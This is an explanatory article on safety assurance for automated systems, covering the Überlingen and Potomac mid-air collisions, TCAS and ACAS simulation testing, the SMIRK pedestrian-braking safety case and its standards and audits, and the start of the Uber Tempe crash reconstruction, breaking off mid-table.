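A resolution advisory prevents a collision only if a pilot follows it, and a controller may be giving that pilot a different instruction at the same time. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, although the collision avoidance systems on both aircraft were working. The collision killed all 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tu-154, which was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and both pilots of the 757, which was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels.

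### Überlingen, second by second

Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet, quickly |
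| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both descending |

Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, reconstructed this timeline from the perspectives of the two crews and the controller, and each party's actions made sense from its own perspective.

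The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and at the second he was guiding a delayed Airbus towards a nearby airport. Because of maintenance, his radar was running in a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning. When he noticed two aircraft at the same altitude, he instructed one to descend, which is a standard solution. His screen did not show TCAS advisories, so he could not see that TCAS had instructed the other aircraft, a Boeing, to descend too. By the time the Boeing's crew reported the descent, he had turned back to the Airbus.

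The Tupolev's crew heard the controller's instruction to descend seven seconds before the TCAS instruction to climb. One of them said, "It says 'climb'", and another replied, "He is guiding us down." Their operations manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The controller then repeated his instruction, which would have sounded like confirmation.

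The two TCAS computers correctly chose opposite directions, and the Boeing's crew followed their advisory promptly. They could not know that the Tupolev's crew had not followed theirs. The Boeing's computer kept calculating as if the Tupolev would climb, and when the vertical gap did not widen, it issued an advisory to descend faster.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, for its controller training and safety management, and Skyguide accepted the criticism. The BFU also found that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules on how pilots should react to advisories were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. FlightGlobal also reports that in 2001, before the collision, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 initially obeyed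 a controller instead of TCAS and missed another airliner by a few metres, with 677 people aboard the two aircraft.

### Two answers: a rule and a new version

ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Engineers also changed the logic to allow for pilots who still do not comply. The version in use in 2002 could reverse an advisory, but it worked poorly when two aircraft were descending or climbing together at nearly the same altitude. Version 7.1 checks for this situation and, if one aircraft is not following its advisory, can reverse the other's. A Boeing in the position of the one at Überlingen could therefore receive "climb" instead of "increase descent". Version 7.1 also replaces the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because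 some pilots responded to the old advisory in the wrong direction.

*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) compares the new version with the old one in the FAA's 8.4 million stress-test encounters. When both aircraft had TCAS and one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near collisions that occurred with the old version and introduced 40 others. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and introduced 23. In most of those 23, an aircraft was climbing or descending at about 5,000 feet a minute and took so long to change direction that the logic wrongly classified it as not complying.

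The new version therefore protects an obedient crew from a disobedient one, but performs slightly worse when both crews obey. Chludzinski considered this acceptable because 21 of the 23 cases also needed an uncommon combination of equipment. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often pilots disobey, which nobody can find out by examining the logic.

### How engineers test whole encounters

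Mid-air collisions are too rare to measure safety by, so engineers simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The simulated flight paths come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. It is usually a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of different variables. The computer might draw an altitude, then a climb rate common at that altitude, then a turn. Lincoln Laboratory fitted one American model to 5.8 million encounters that 180 radars recorded over 90 days. The European model used more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) explains that the model's builders removed the effect of collision avoidance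 advisories from the recorded tracks. Otherwise, the model would have produced aircraft that were already avoiding each other before the simulated system acted.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 10,000 near collisions without a collision avoidance system and 200 with one. The risk ratio is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02. The 200 may include 150 near collisions that the system failed to prevent and 50 that it caused by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The ratio doesn't separate the two, so a system with a low ratio can still cause some near collisions. The ratio also applies only to the mix of encounters that was simulated.

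The simulation must also model the pilot. In ICAO's standard model, the pilot responds to the first advisory after five seconds and to any later one after 2.5 seconds, then accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of g, or slightly harder if the advisory reverses or strengthens. At a quarter of g, a level aircraft reaches a climb of 1,500 feet a minute in about three seconds.

Real pilots do not reliably follow collision avoidance advisories. In about 81,000 encounters near large American airports, excluding parallel approaches, pilots responded to 62% of initial climb or descend advisories. A European study of 1,176 advisories found that eight seconds after the initial advisory, 10% of crews had done nothing or moved the wrong way. For climb and descend advisories alone, the figure was 27%. Some decisions not to follow an advisory may have been sensible, since pilots who reported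 making them most often said they could see the other aircraft.

Validation studies have usually accounted for pilots who ignore advisories by rerunning the simulation with one unresponsive pilot and taking a weighted average of the two results. In the example above, suppose the risk ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.2 when one pilot ignores the advisories. With a 90% response rate, the usual calculation gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038. But if each of the two pilots independently has a 10% chance of ignoring the advisories, both respond in 81% of encounters, one responds in 18% and neither responds in 1%. The system has no effect when neither responds, so the risk ratio is 0.81 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.062. For the same avoidance logic and response rate, the usual calculation therefore underestimates the risk ratio by more than a third.

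### Adding imperfect pilots and sensors

Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated this variation with an agent-based model, in which each aircraft, sensor, collision avoidance system and pilot is a separate component that reacts to the others during the encounter. The simulation uses the Monte Carlo method, running each encounter many times with different random errors and reactions.

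He generated sets of 50,000 encounters that would all end in a near collision without a collision avoidance system. In one set the aircraft flew straight, in another they turned, in a third they changed their rate of climb or descent, and in a fourth they did both. The aircraft met at 12,000 feet, at speeds of 250 to 300 knots, and both had either TCAS II or a development version of ACAS Xa. Each encounter ran 20 times, making a million runs per set. Altimeter errors had a standard deviation of about 54 feet, and the measurements of distance and bearing also contained errors.

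The table shows how many near collisions remained per 10,000 encounters, with TCAS II first and ACAS Xa second.

| Pilots | Straight | Turns | Vertical changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the standard model | 0.01 / 0 | 20.8 / 0.5 | 18.0 / 16.0 | 39.3 / 34.3 |
| Both respond, but with varying speed and strength | 0.2 / 0 | 23.4 / 2.8 | 23.4 / 21.4 | 46.3 / 48.9 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, but usually follows later ones | 12.0 / 14.4 | 38.9 / 31.4 | 46.6 / 43.0 | 76.1 / 94.7 |
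| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory | 111 / 103 | 134 / 119 | 163 / 154 | 195 / 211 |

In these rows, switching between TCAS II and ACAS Xa changes the result by at most about 20 near collisions. Replacing standard pilots with those in the last row adds between 103 and 177. Stroeve concludes that pilot response matters far more than the choice of system.

Part of that result follows from his assumptions. If each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring everything, neither responds in 1% of encounters, and these account for 100 of the near collisions in every cell of the last row. The 10% figure is reasonable given the European response data, but the American data would support a higher figure. The exception in the table is when the aircraft turn and the pilots always respond. The choice of system then matters more than variation in the pilots' timing, because TCAS II often issues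 its advisory too late.

Stroeve's comparison of the two systems applies even more narrowly. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, estimated ACAS Xa's safety benefit over TCAS II at 16 to 24% when pilots comply and about 47% when one does not. But it found TCAS II more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, and all of Stroeve's encounters took place in that band. He draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

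ACAS Xa has a new decision logic but nearly the same cockpit displays as TCAS II. However, his finding about pilots suggests that an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, which some Airbus aircraft already have, might prevent more collisions than further work on the logic.

### Why small errors do not stay small

The usual way to allow for altimeter errors is to simulate an encounter once with perfect altimeters and add a random error to the final vertical distance. This assumes that an altimeter error of 50 feet changes that distance by about 50 feet.

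Stroeve describes an encounter in which the usual method of accounting for sensor error badly underestimates the danger. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot responds to the advisories. With perfect sensors, that pilot gets an advisory to keep descending and, five seconds later, one to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, the second advisory can instead be to descend faster, which leads to a near collision. The two altimeters' combined error has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. Under the usual method, only an error almost 17 times that size would turn 1,376 feet into a near collision, so the method would treat the danger as practically non-existent.

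In all three sets of encounters with turns or vertical changes, the usual method underestimated near collisions, by 5 to 7% for TCAS II and by 9 to 39% for the newer ACAS Xa. The 39% comes from the turning encounters, where ACAS Xa left so few near collisions that the absolute difference was only about 26 in a million.

### Two aircraft that cannot pass

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives guidance well before a resolution advisory is necessary. It marks the headings that a remote pilot should avoid to remain "well clear" of other traffic. Stroeve simulated a remote pilot who follows this guidance strictly and returns to the planned route as soon as it allows.

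In one encounter, two aircraft fly at 110 knots on tracks that converge at 45 degrees. Only the one with the other on its right manoeuvres, as the rules of the air require. The following then happens:

1. The guidance marks the current heading as unsafe, and the remote pilot turns away from the other aircraft.
2. The two aircraft now fly almost side by side. They are no longer converging, so the guidance permits a turn back.
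3. The pilot turns back towards the planned route, which lies on the far side of the other aircraft.
4. The aircraft converge again. Because they have the same speed, neither has gained enough of a lead to pass in front, and the guidance marks the heading as unsafe once more.

The cycle repeats, and the aircraft drifts further from its route. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which processes keep reacting to each other but never finish their tasks. If both remote pilots follow the guidance, each aircraft can force the other away from its destination. Stroeve's simulations covered ten minutes, but nothing in the repeating pattern would stop it from continuing after that.

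Small changes to the encounter can break the cycle. At a 90-degree angle, the manoeuvring aircraft passes the other one after three pairs of turns and an extra 5.1 kilometres. At 45 degrees, it can also pass if it is faster, because it gains a little ground in each cycle, but it flies an extra 10.6 kilometres. A quicker response does not help at 45 degrees. Random sensor errors sometimes help by sending the aircraft behind the other one, but in Stroeve's example it then came closer than the well-clear limit.

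This is a clear case of emergent behaviour. The guidance keeps the aircraft apart, the pilot follows it while trying to reach the destination, and the other aircraft flies straight, as it is entitled to. An engineer who tested whether the guidance recommended a safe heading at each moment would find nothing wrong. The failure depends on the angle, the two speeds and the pilot's habit of turning back, and it appears only in a closed-loop simulation of several minutes.

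A human remote pilot would probably notice the pattern and slow down, pass behind the other aircraft or call a controller, but an automatic pilot that strictly follows the guidance would do so only if its designers had anticipated the problem.

### Testing a design on the models that shaped it

Repeated adjustment may have fitted ACAS X too closely to its designers' simulations. If so, a regulator who tests the finished system with the same models of pilots and sensor errors will tend to get good results even if those models are unrealistic.

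Some of Stroeve's results fit this objection. Varying the timing and strength of pilots' responses multiplied near collisions in the manoeuvring sets by 1.1 to 1.3 for TCAS II, but by 1.3 to 6 for ACAS Xa. A system tuned for a pilot who always responds after five seconds might well behave like this. But the results do not establish that tuning is the cause, and Stroeve offers it only as a possible explanation. Repeating the optimisation with varied pilots and sensor errors in the design simulations would test directly whether the difference disappears. Outside teams cannot easily do this because the decision model and penalties are unpublished.

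EUROCONTROL's validation partly answers the objection. It used European encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, and looked for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II. One set of criteria covered encounters like the one at Überlingen. However, the study adapted its encounter model from Lincoln Laboratory's, assumed that responsive pilots followed the ICAO standard, and kept the customary calculation for altimeter errors. Testing with new flight paths cannot expose a weakness that comes from one of those shared assumptions.

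Computing time is a poor reason for keeping them, since Stroeve's million runs took between three and seven hours on an ordinary eight-core computer. EUROCONTROL found ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations but recommended monitoring it in service. It noted that two recent faults in TCAS II equipment were missed during careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct.

### The Potomac collision

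On 29 January 2025, an airliner equipped with TCAS II and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that TCAS alerted the airliner's crew to traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but issued no resolution advisory. TCAS was working as designed, because it withholds resolution advisories from descending aircraft below 900 feet to limit unnecessary alerts near airports.

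As at Überlingen, the collision had causes beyond the collision-avoidance logic. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, and had asked the airliner to switch runways about five minutes before the crash (NTSB, 2026). The NTSB also blamed the placement of the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

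Investigators then simulated the same encounter with newer equipment:

- ACAS Xa on the airliner would have alerted its crew to traffic eight seconds earlier than TCAS II did. With its present altitude limits, it would not have issued a resolution advisory either.
- Lowering the limit for ACAS Xa's resolution advisories to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.
- A prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, cut the risk by more than 50% with no change to the airliner's TCAS. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told an NTSB hearing that it would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

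These results make a good case for ACAS Xr, which is still in development, but they depend on how the crews would have responded to the warnings. A traffic alert only prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre on that basis alone. In NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), two pilots flew the airliner's approach in a simulator and received such an alert. Both rated their workload as intolerable, and one said he had "very little spare capacity". Investigators also asked five of the airline's pilots about the altitude below which TCAS withholds resolution advisories, and only one knew it.

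The NTSB wants the FAA to lower the limits. In early 2026 it complained that a bill before Congress would, by its reading, require only a study of whether this was feasible. The question is worth studying, because a lower limit could produce more unnecessary advisories on ordinary approaches. EUROCONTROL warns that frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore advisories, and a simulation that assumes pilots comply at a fixed rate would miss that effect.

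## A pedestrian emergency brake and its safety case

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, a pedestrian detector has no complete table of correct answers to reproduce, so its developers must argue from examples that it will work on people who don't appear in them. Few of these arguments are public.

SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake, is an exception. Swedish researchers and companies built it so that they could publish it with a complete safety case for its learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes both. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. The detector's scores are now out of date, but the reasoning behind them is still unusually easy to inspect.

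The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, model safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence that fits into a ready-made pattern of argument. A full case has 34 items of evidence and argument.

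### What SMIRK does

A radar detects an object ahead, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds. A monitor then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few written rules exclude physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

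SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate, is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

### From "do not hit the pedestrian" to 93%

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. SMIRK has only one, which is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, the partners identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

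The next stage turns the system requirement into something a tester can measure. These are the main steps for missed pedestrians:

| Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds | An earlier research system; the team checked the figure against braking distances |
| Recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
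| Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres | Inspired by earlier research on monitors |
| In 99% of sequences of five successive images, miss the pedestrian at most once | Adapted from a published study of pedestrian crossings |

The 93% accuracy requirement is the weakest part of the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues give "an accuracy of at least 0.93" as an example of a performance requirement and say that their examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues adopted the figure and report that a feasibility study and system tests confirmed it for SMIRK. Such tests can show that a detector reaches 93% and that the car then usually stops, but they cannot show that 93% is safe enough, because that depends on how much risk people will accept.

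Under AMLAS, someone should have made that decision earlier. The system's safety requirements should state what risk is acceptable, based for example on an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users. SMIRK's requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent doesn't state an acceptable risk, so the team had no basis for calculating a detection rate.

Even a well-founded 93% detection rate would not show that SMIRK brakes for every kind of pedestrian. At ten images a second, the detector gets about 40 chances to spot a pedestrian in four seconds, so if it misses 7% of images at random, it will practically never miss all 40. But if that 7% consists of all the images of one kind of person, SMIRK will never brake for anyone of that kind. The requirement on successive images is meant to expose such concentrated misses.

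### Data and training

In the third stage, the team wrote data requirements under the four headings AMLAS prescribes: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For instance, images must come from the height of the car's camera, cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, and have labels that enclose the whole pedestrian. The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances.

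Synthetic data is easy to label accurately because the pedestrian's position is set in the simulator. Human labels are less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a medical model whose errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote.

To balance the data, the team had to judge whom to protect. People under 20 make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. The team roughly matched the demographics of those killed, adding some extra women for fairness, so children make up 12.5% of the data. If the team had given more weight to injuries, it could have justified including twice as many children.

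The team also trained the detector on one set of figures (a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes) and verified it on another (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker). This is a tougher test than new pictures of the training figures, but it involves only three new figures.

Examples of things that are not pedestrians were scarcer still, because a simulator contains only what someone puts in it. Only about 2% of the development images had no pedestrian, and most of those showed empty scenes. A few showed a cylinder, and Borg and colleagues found these essential for teaching the network to tell people from simple shapes. Real roads also have dogs, bins and signs, and the data provides no evidence of how the network would handle them.

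During training, the developers set the confidence threshold, the score above which the network reports a pedestrian, to 0.448. A lower threshold would detect more pedestrians but also produce more false positives. At 0.448, the false positive rate was limited to 0.1% per image on their validation data, but it was 0.21% on the verification data. The detector alone therefore failed this requirement and depended on the monitor to meet it.

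### The monitor for unfamiliar inputs

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The developers trained it on the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and others badly. SMIRK measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and does not brake if the difference exceeds a threshold.

In this design, the monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot correct a miss. It can prevent ghost braking, but it adds a miss whenever it rejects a real person. It would also probably accept a life-size cardboard figure, which looks much like the training images.

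The team switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. An early version examined the whole camera image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. The final version therefore examines only the box around the object.

Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the object stays rejected. This is a defensible way to avoid ghost braking when only one object is ever present, but one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

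### Verification

A company that had not helped train the model carried out the fifth stage. The table shows the results of that stage, within 80 metres unless stated otherwise.

| | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 metres | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
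| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The verification team concluded that SMIRK with its monitor met every requirement. An assessor would have several questions.

The limit in the last row is 3%, but the written requirement is success in 99% of sequences, which allows only 1% to fail. SMIRK's result of 2.3% therefore passes the test without meeting the requirement. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the two limits differ.

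The first row is also misleading. Its denominator includes several thousand images with no pedestrians, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. The detector alone came close to that score, missing 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images.

With the monitor, misses rose from 210 to 2,972. The monitor removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, about nine good detections for each false one. The ratio would be better on a road where most objects were not pedestrians, since 97% of the verification images contained one. But all the lost detections were within 50 metres, and they were very unevenly distributed:

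| Figure | Correct detections that the monitor rejected |
|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2,546 |
| Child | 203 |
| Businesswoman | 13 |

The worker probably looked least like the three training figures. If each test figure appeared in about a third of the images within 50 metres, as the identical scenarios suggest, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8.5% of its images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate for all figures was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues examined the child's results separately as the most troublesome in the data and showed that they met the requirements, but did not do the same for the worker.

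How dangerous this would be depends on the car's speed. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so SMIRK should start braking for a stationary worker before reaching the range where the rejections occurred. At 40 km/h, it travels only 44 metres in that time, so SMIRK makes its first decision within that range.

The results for successive images matter because the timing of misses affects braking. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 200 images, a miss rate of 5%. One misses every twentieth image, which hardly delays braking. The other misses ten in a row, so at ten images a second it detects nothing for a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres.

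If misses were independent and each had probability p, the chance of two or more in five images would be:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup> − 5p(1 − p)<sup>4</sup>

With the monitor, p is about 1.9%, which gives a rate of about 0.35%. SMIRK's actual rate was 2.3%, more than six times as high, so its misses came in clusters.

### Deployment in the simulator

The last stage tests the model in the complete system. Six features of an encounter with a pedestrian, such as the pedestrian's position and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The team tested 25, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. This selection could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. Another 13 scenarios used simple shapes, and the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

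SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the construction worker, and it never braked for a shape. These results provide some reassurance about the monitor, but four encounters with the construction worker are too few to rule out a fault that affects one image in twelve.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres a second to about 3. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres a second (about 58 km/h). The car and pedestrian closed the distance in about a second. A second of full braking should have slowed the car much more, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

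Both tests count as successes because SMIRK is only required to start braking in time for a four-second warning, or at once if there is less time. The car does not have to stop. This may be reasonable, since no brake can prevent every collision, but "do not hit the pedestrian" became an easier requirement before any machine learning was involved. The second of the 4+1 principles, preserving a requirement's intent as it becomes more detailed, is meant to catch such changes.

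Nobody certified SMIRK. Borg and colleagues claim to have sufficient evidence that its learned component is safe in its very small domain, but the only outside assessors were the academic reviewers of their paper. The industrial partners worried so much about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, a record that an assessor of a real product would need.

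### Two disciplines, two kinds of error

Data science supplied the network, the split between training and test data, the confidence threshold and the autoencoder. Safety engineering supplied the list of hazards, the operational design domain, formal inspections of the requirements and the links from each requirement to its evidence.

Data scientists and safety engineers count errors differently. Data scientists judge a detection by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK's team required at least 0.5. Suppose a distant child is 4 pixels wide and 10 high, and the network draws a box of the right size 2 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 20 pixels and cover 60, so the score is 0.33 and the detection counts as a false positive. A safety engineer would count it as a success, because the car should brake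 for the child. With the monitor on, 512 of the 533 false positives at all distances were detections of the child, nearly all of them more than 80 metres away.

The team spent a lot of time explaining this to its own members, and eventually reserved "ghost braking" for mistakes by the whole system.

Average precision, another measure, summarises how well a detector avoids both misses and false positives across thresholds. The team used it to choose the best version of the model. Adding the monitor lowered it only from 0.9945 to 0.988 within 80 metres, even though misses increased 14-fold. Hawkins and colleagues warn that no such measure captures safety directly. In their example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30, but a data scientist would count each as one error.

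### How the standards try to join them

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* reports an analysis by Salay and colleagues, who found that machine learning could satisfy much of the standard but not all of it. For example, the standard requires engineers to break a design into a hierarchy of parts, which they cannot do with a neural network.

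ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a working system behaves dangerously, and change the system if the risk is too high. They then test the known dangerous scenarios and search for new ones. When they find one, they add it to the known list and repeat the process.

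This lets the safety analysis include a data scientist's error. The worker's appearance, for instance, would be a triggering condition because it leads the monitor to mistake a person for an anomaly even though every part works. However, under ISO 21448, each developer decides how to collect evidence and how much is enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, starts from the AI component and sets out processes for developing it and monitoring its performance throughout its life. According to *What's Really Different with AI?*, the specification assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards and written the system's requirements. It requires traceability between these and the AI component but gives no specific method for achieving it. A team that followed both documents would therefore still have to decide what detection rate makes the car safe enough.

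### Is the trouble AI or the open road?

*What's Really Different with AI?* also argues that engineers blame AI for many problems that would affect any system in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. It acknowledges that some problems are specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data, large changes in output after small changes in input, and models that nobody can inspect. It recommends that engineers analyse the system's behaviour before they consider how it will be built.

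Its example is a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The vehicle is driving too fast to stop because its specification did not mention hidden areas where people might be. A system with hand-written rules would have the same fault. The use of AI matters only at the next step, when the engineers add hidden areas to the specification and the training data must therefore include labelled examples of them.

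Much of SMIRK's case fits this argument. It leaves out cyclists, dusk, animals and people lying on the road, all of which developers would have to consider for a detector built by any method. It also doesn't state what risk is acceptable, which isn't a machine-learning problem either. SMIRK hasn't been tested on pedestrians behind parked cars. Its data requirements mention "occlusion", but the occluded pedestrians in its tests were those at the edge of the camera's view. The detector still missed 16% of them, or 22% with the monitor.

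The construction worker is a counterexample. The simulated world was almost closed, and the team had listed male road workers among the people in it, so the specification was complete on this point. The problem arose because the training images contained no such worker and the monitor treated unfamiliarity as a sign of a ghost. Engineers who analysed the car's behaviour as carefully as *What's Really Different with AI?* recommends could still have missed the problem unless they also examined the monitor's results for each figure.

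### Who can audit such a case

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, discussed safety cases with industry, accident insurers, and experts in work safety and standards. Adler and Klaes (2022) summarise the results in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*.

Adler and Klaes explain why auditors cannot simply extend the existing checklists. Many safety standards assign a function a safety integrity level according to its risk and prescribe measures for each level. At the highest level, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times when needed, and learned classifiers fall far short of that. They therefore want developers to argue the safety case for each system individually. Developers would first show that they had avoided learned models as far as practicable and limited the consequences of errors. They would then show that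 they had reduced the probability of failure as far as practicable and that this probability met a stated target.

SMIRK could not satisfy the last condition, because it has no target for how often the whole system may fail. Its 7% limit on misses applies to single images, so it cannot be compared with a failure rate per emergency.

Auditing such an argument requires expertise in both safety and data science. Both are scarce, and Adler and Klaes say that people with a rich background in both are extremely rare. SMIRK shows why an auditor needs both. A data scientist could be satisfied with the average precision of 0.988, and a safety engineer could be satisfied that every requirement had a test result and an independent tester. To find the problem with the worker, an auditor has to break down the misses by figure and then check whether SMIRK would have started braking before those misses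 occurred.

The workshops found other obstacles. There are no objective criteria for accepting a safety case, so two auditors may disagree. Suppliers may want to keep parts of the argument secret, which makes its flaws harder to find. Checklists can be faster and cheaper than safety cases because they require less reasoning. The project recommended trial projects, support for writing standards, and a change of culture in both fields, with safety engineers relying less on checklists and AI developers adopting more rigorous engineering.

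### Later safety cases

Since SMIRK, researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of learned component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists applications of AMLAS and related methods to the part of Baidu's open-source Apollo system that predicts other road users' paths, and to Quanser vehicles that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The paper itself is about vision-language-action models, which process images and text and produce driving actions. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector. Developers then could not write a requirement like "miss no more than 7% within 50 metres" for one component, and would need evidence from the behaviour of the whole model.

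*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a learned object detector for automated parking, an example closer to SMIRK. It translates the safety argument into a form a computer can process, then calculates confidence values from evidence about the model and its operating conditions. These values could show when a car is operating outside the conditions assumed in its safety case, which a document written before deployment cannot do.

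However, Adler and Klaes cite an earlier study of methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, which found no plausible justification for relying on any of them to decide which critical systems to deploy. To calculate confidence for SMIRK, someone would also have had to decide whether the limit for failed sequences was 1% or 3%.

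## The Tempe crash of 2018

SMIRK has braked only in a simulator. In 2018, Uber was testing a car on public roads. Like SMIRK, the car combined a learned classifier with written rules about when to brake. On the evening of 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash, largely from the car's data.

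The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an automated driving system. An employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Uber had replaced all the software rules described below by December 2018. The crash predates commercial robotaxi fleets and UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of automated vehicles.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The woman was crossing from its left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

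| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the same two predictions |
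| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown, partly in the car's lane | Standing still; the car plans to steer around her |
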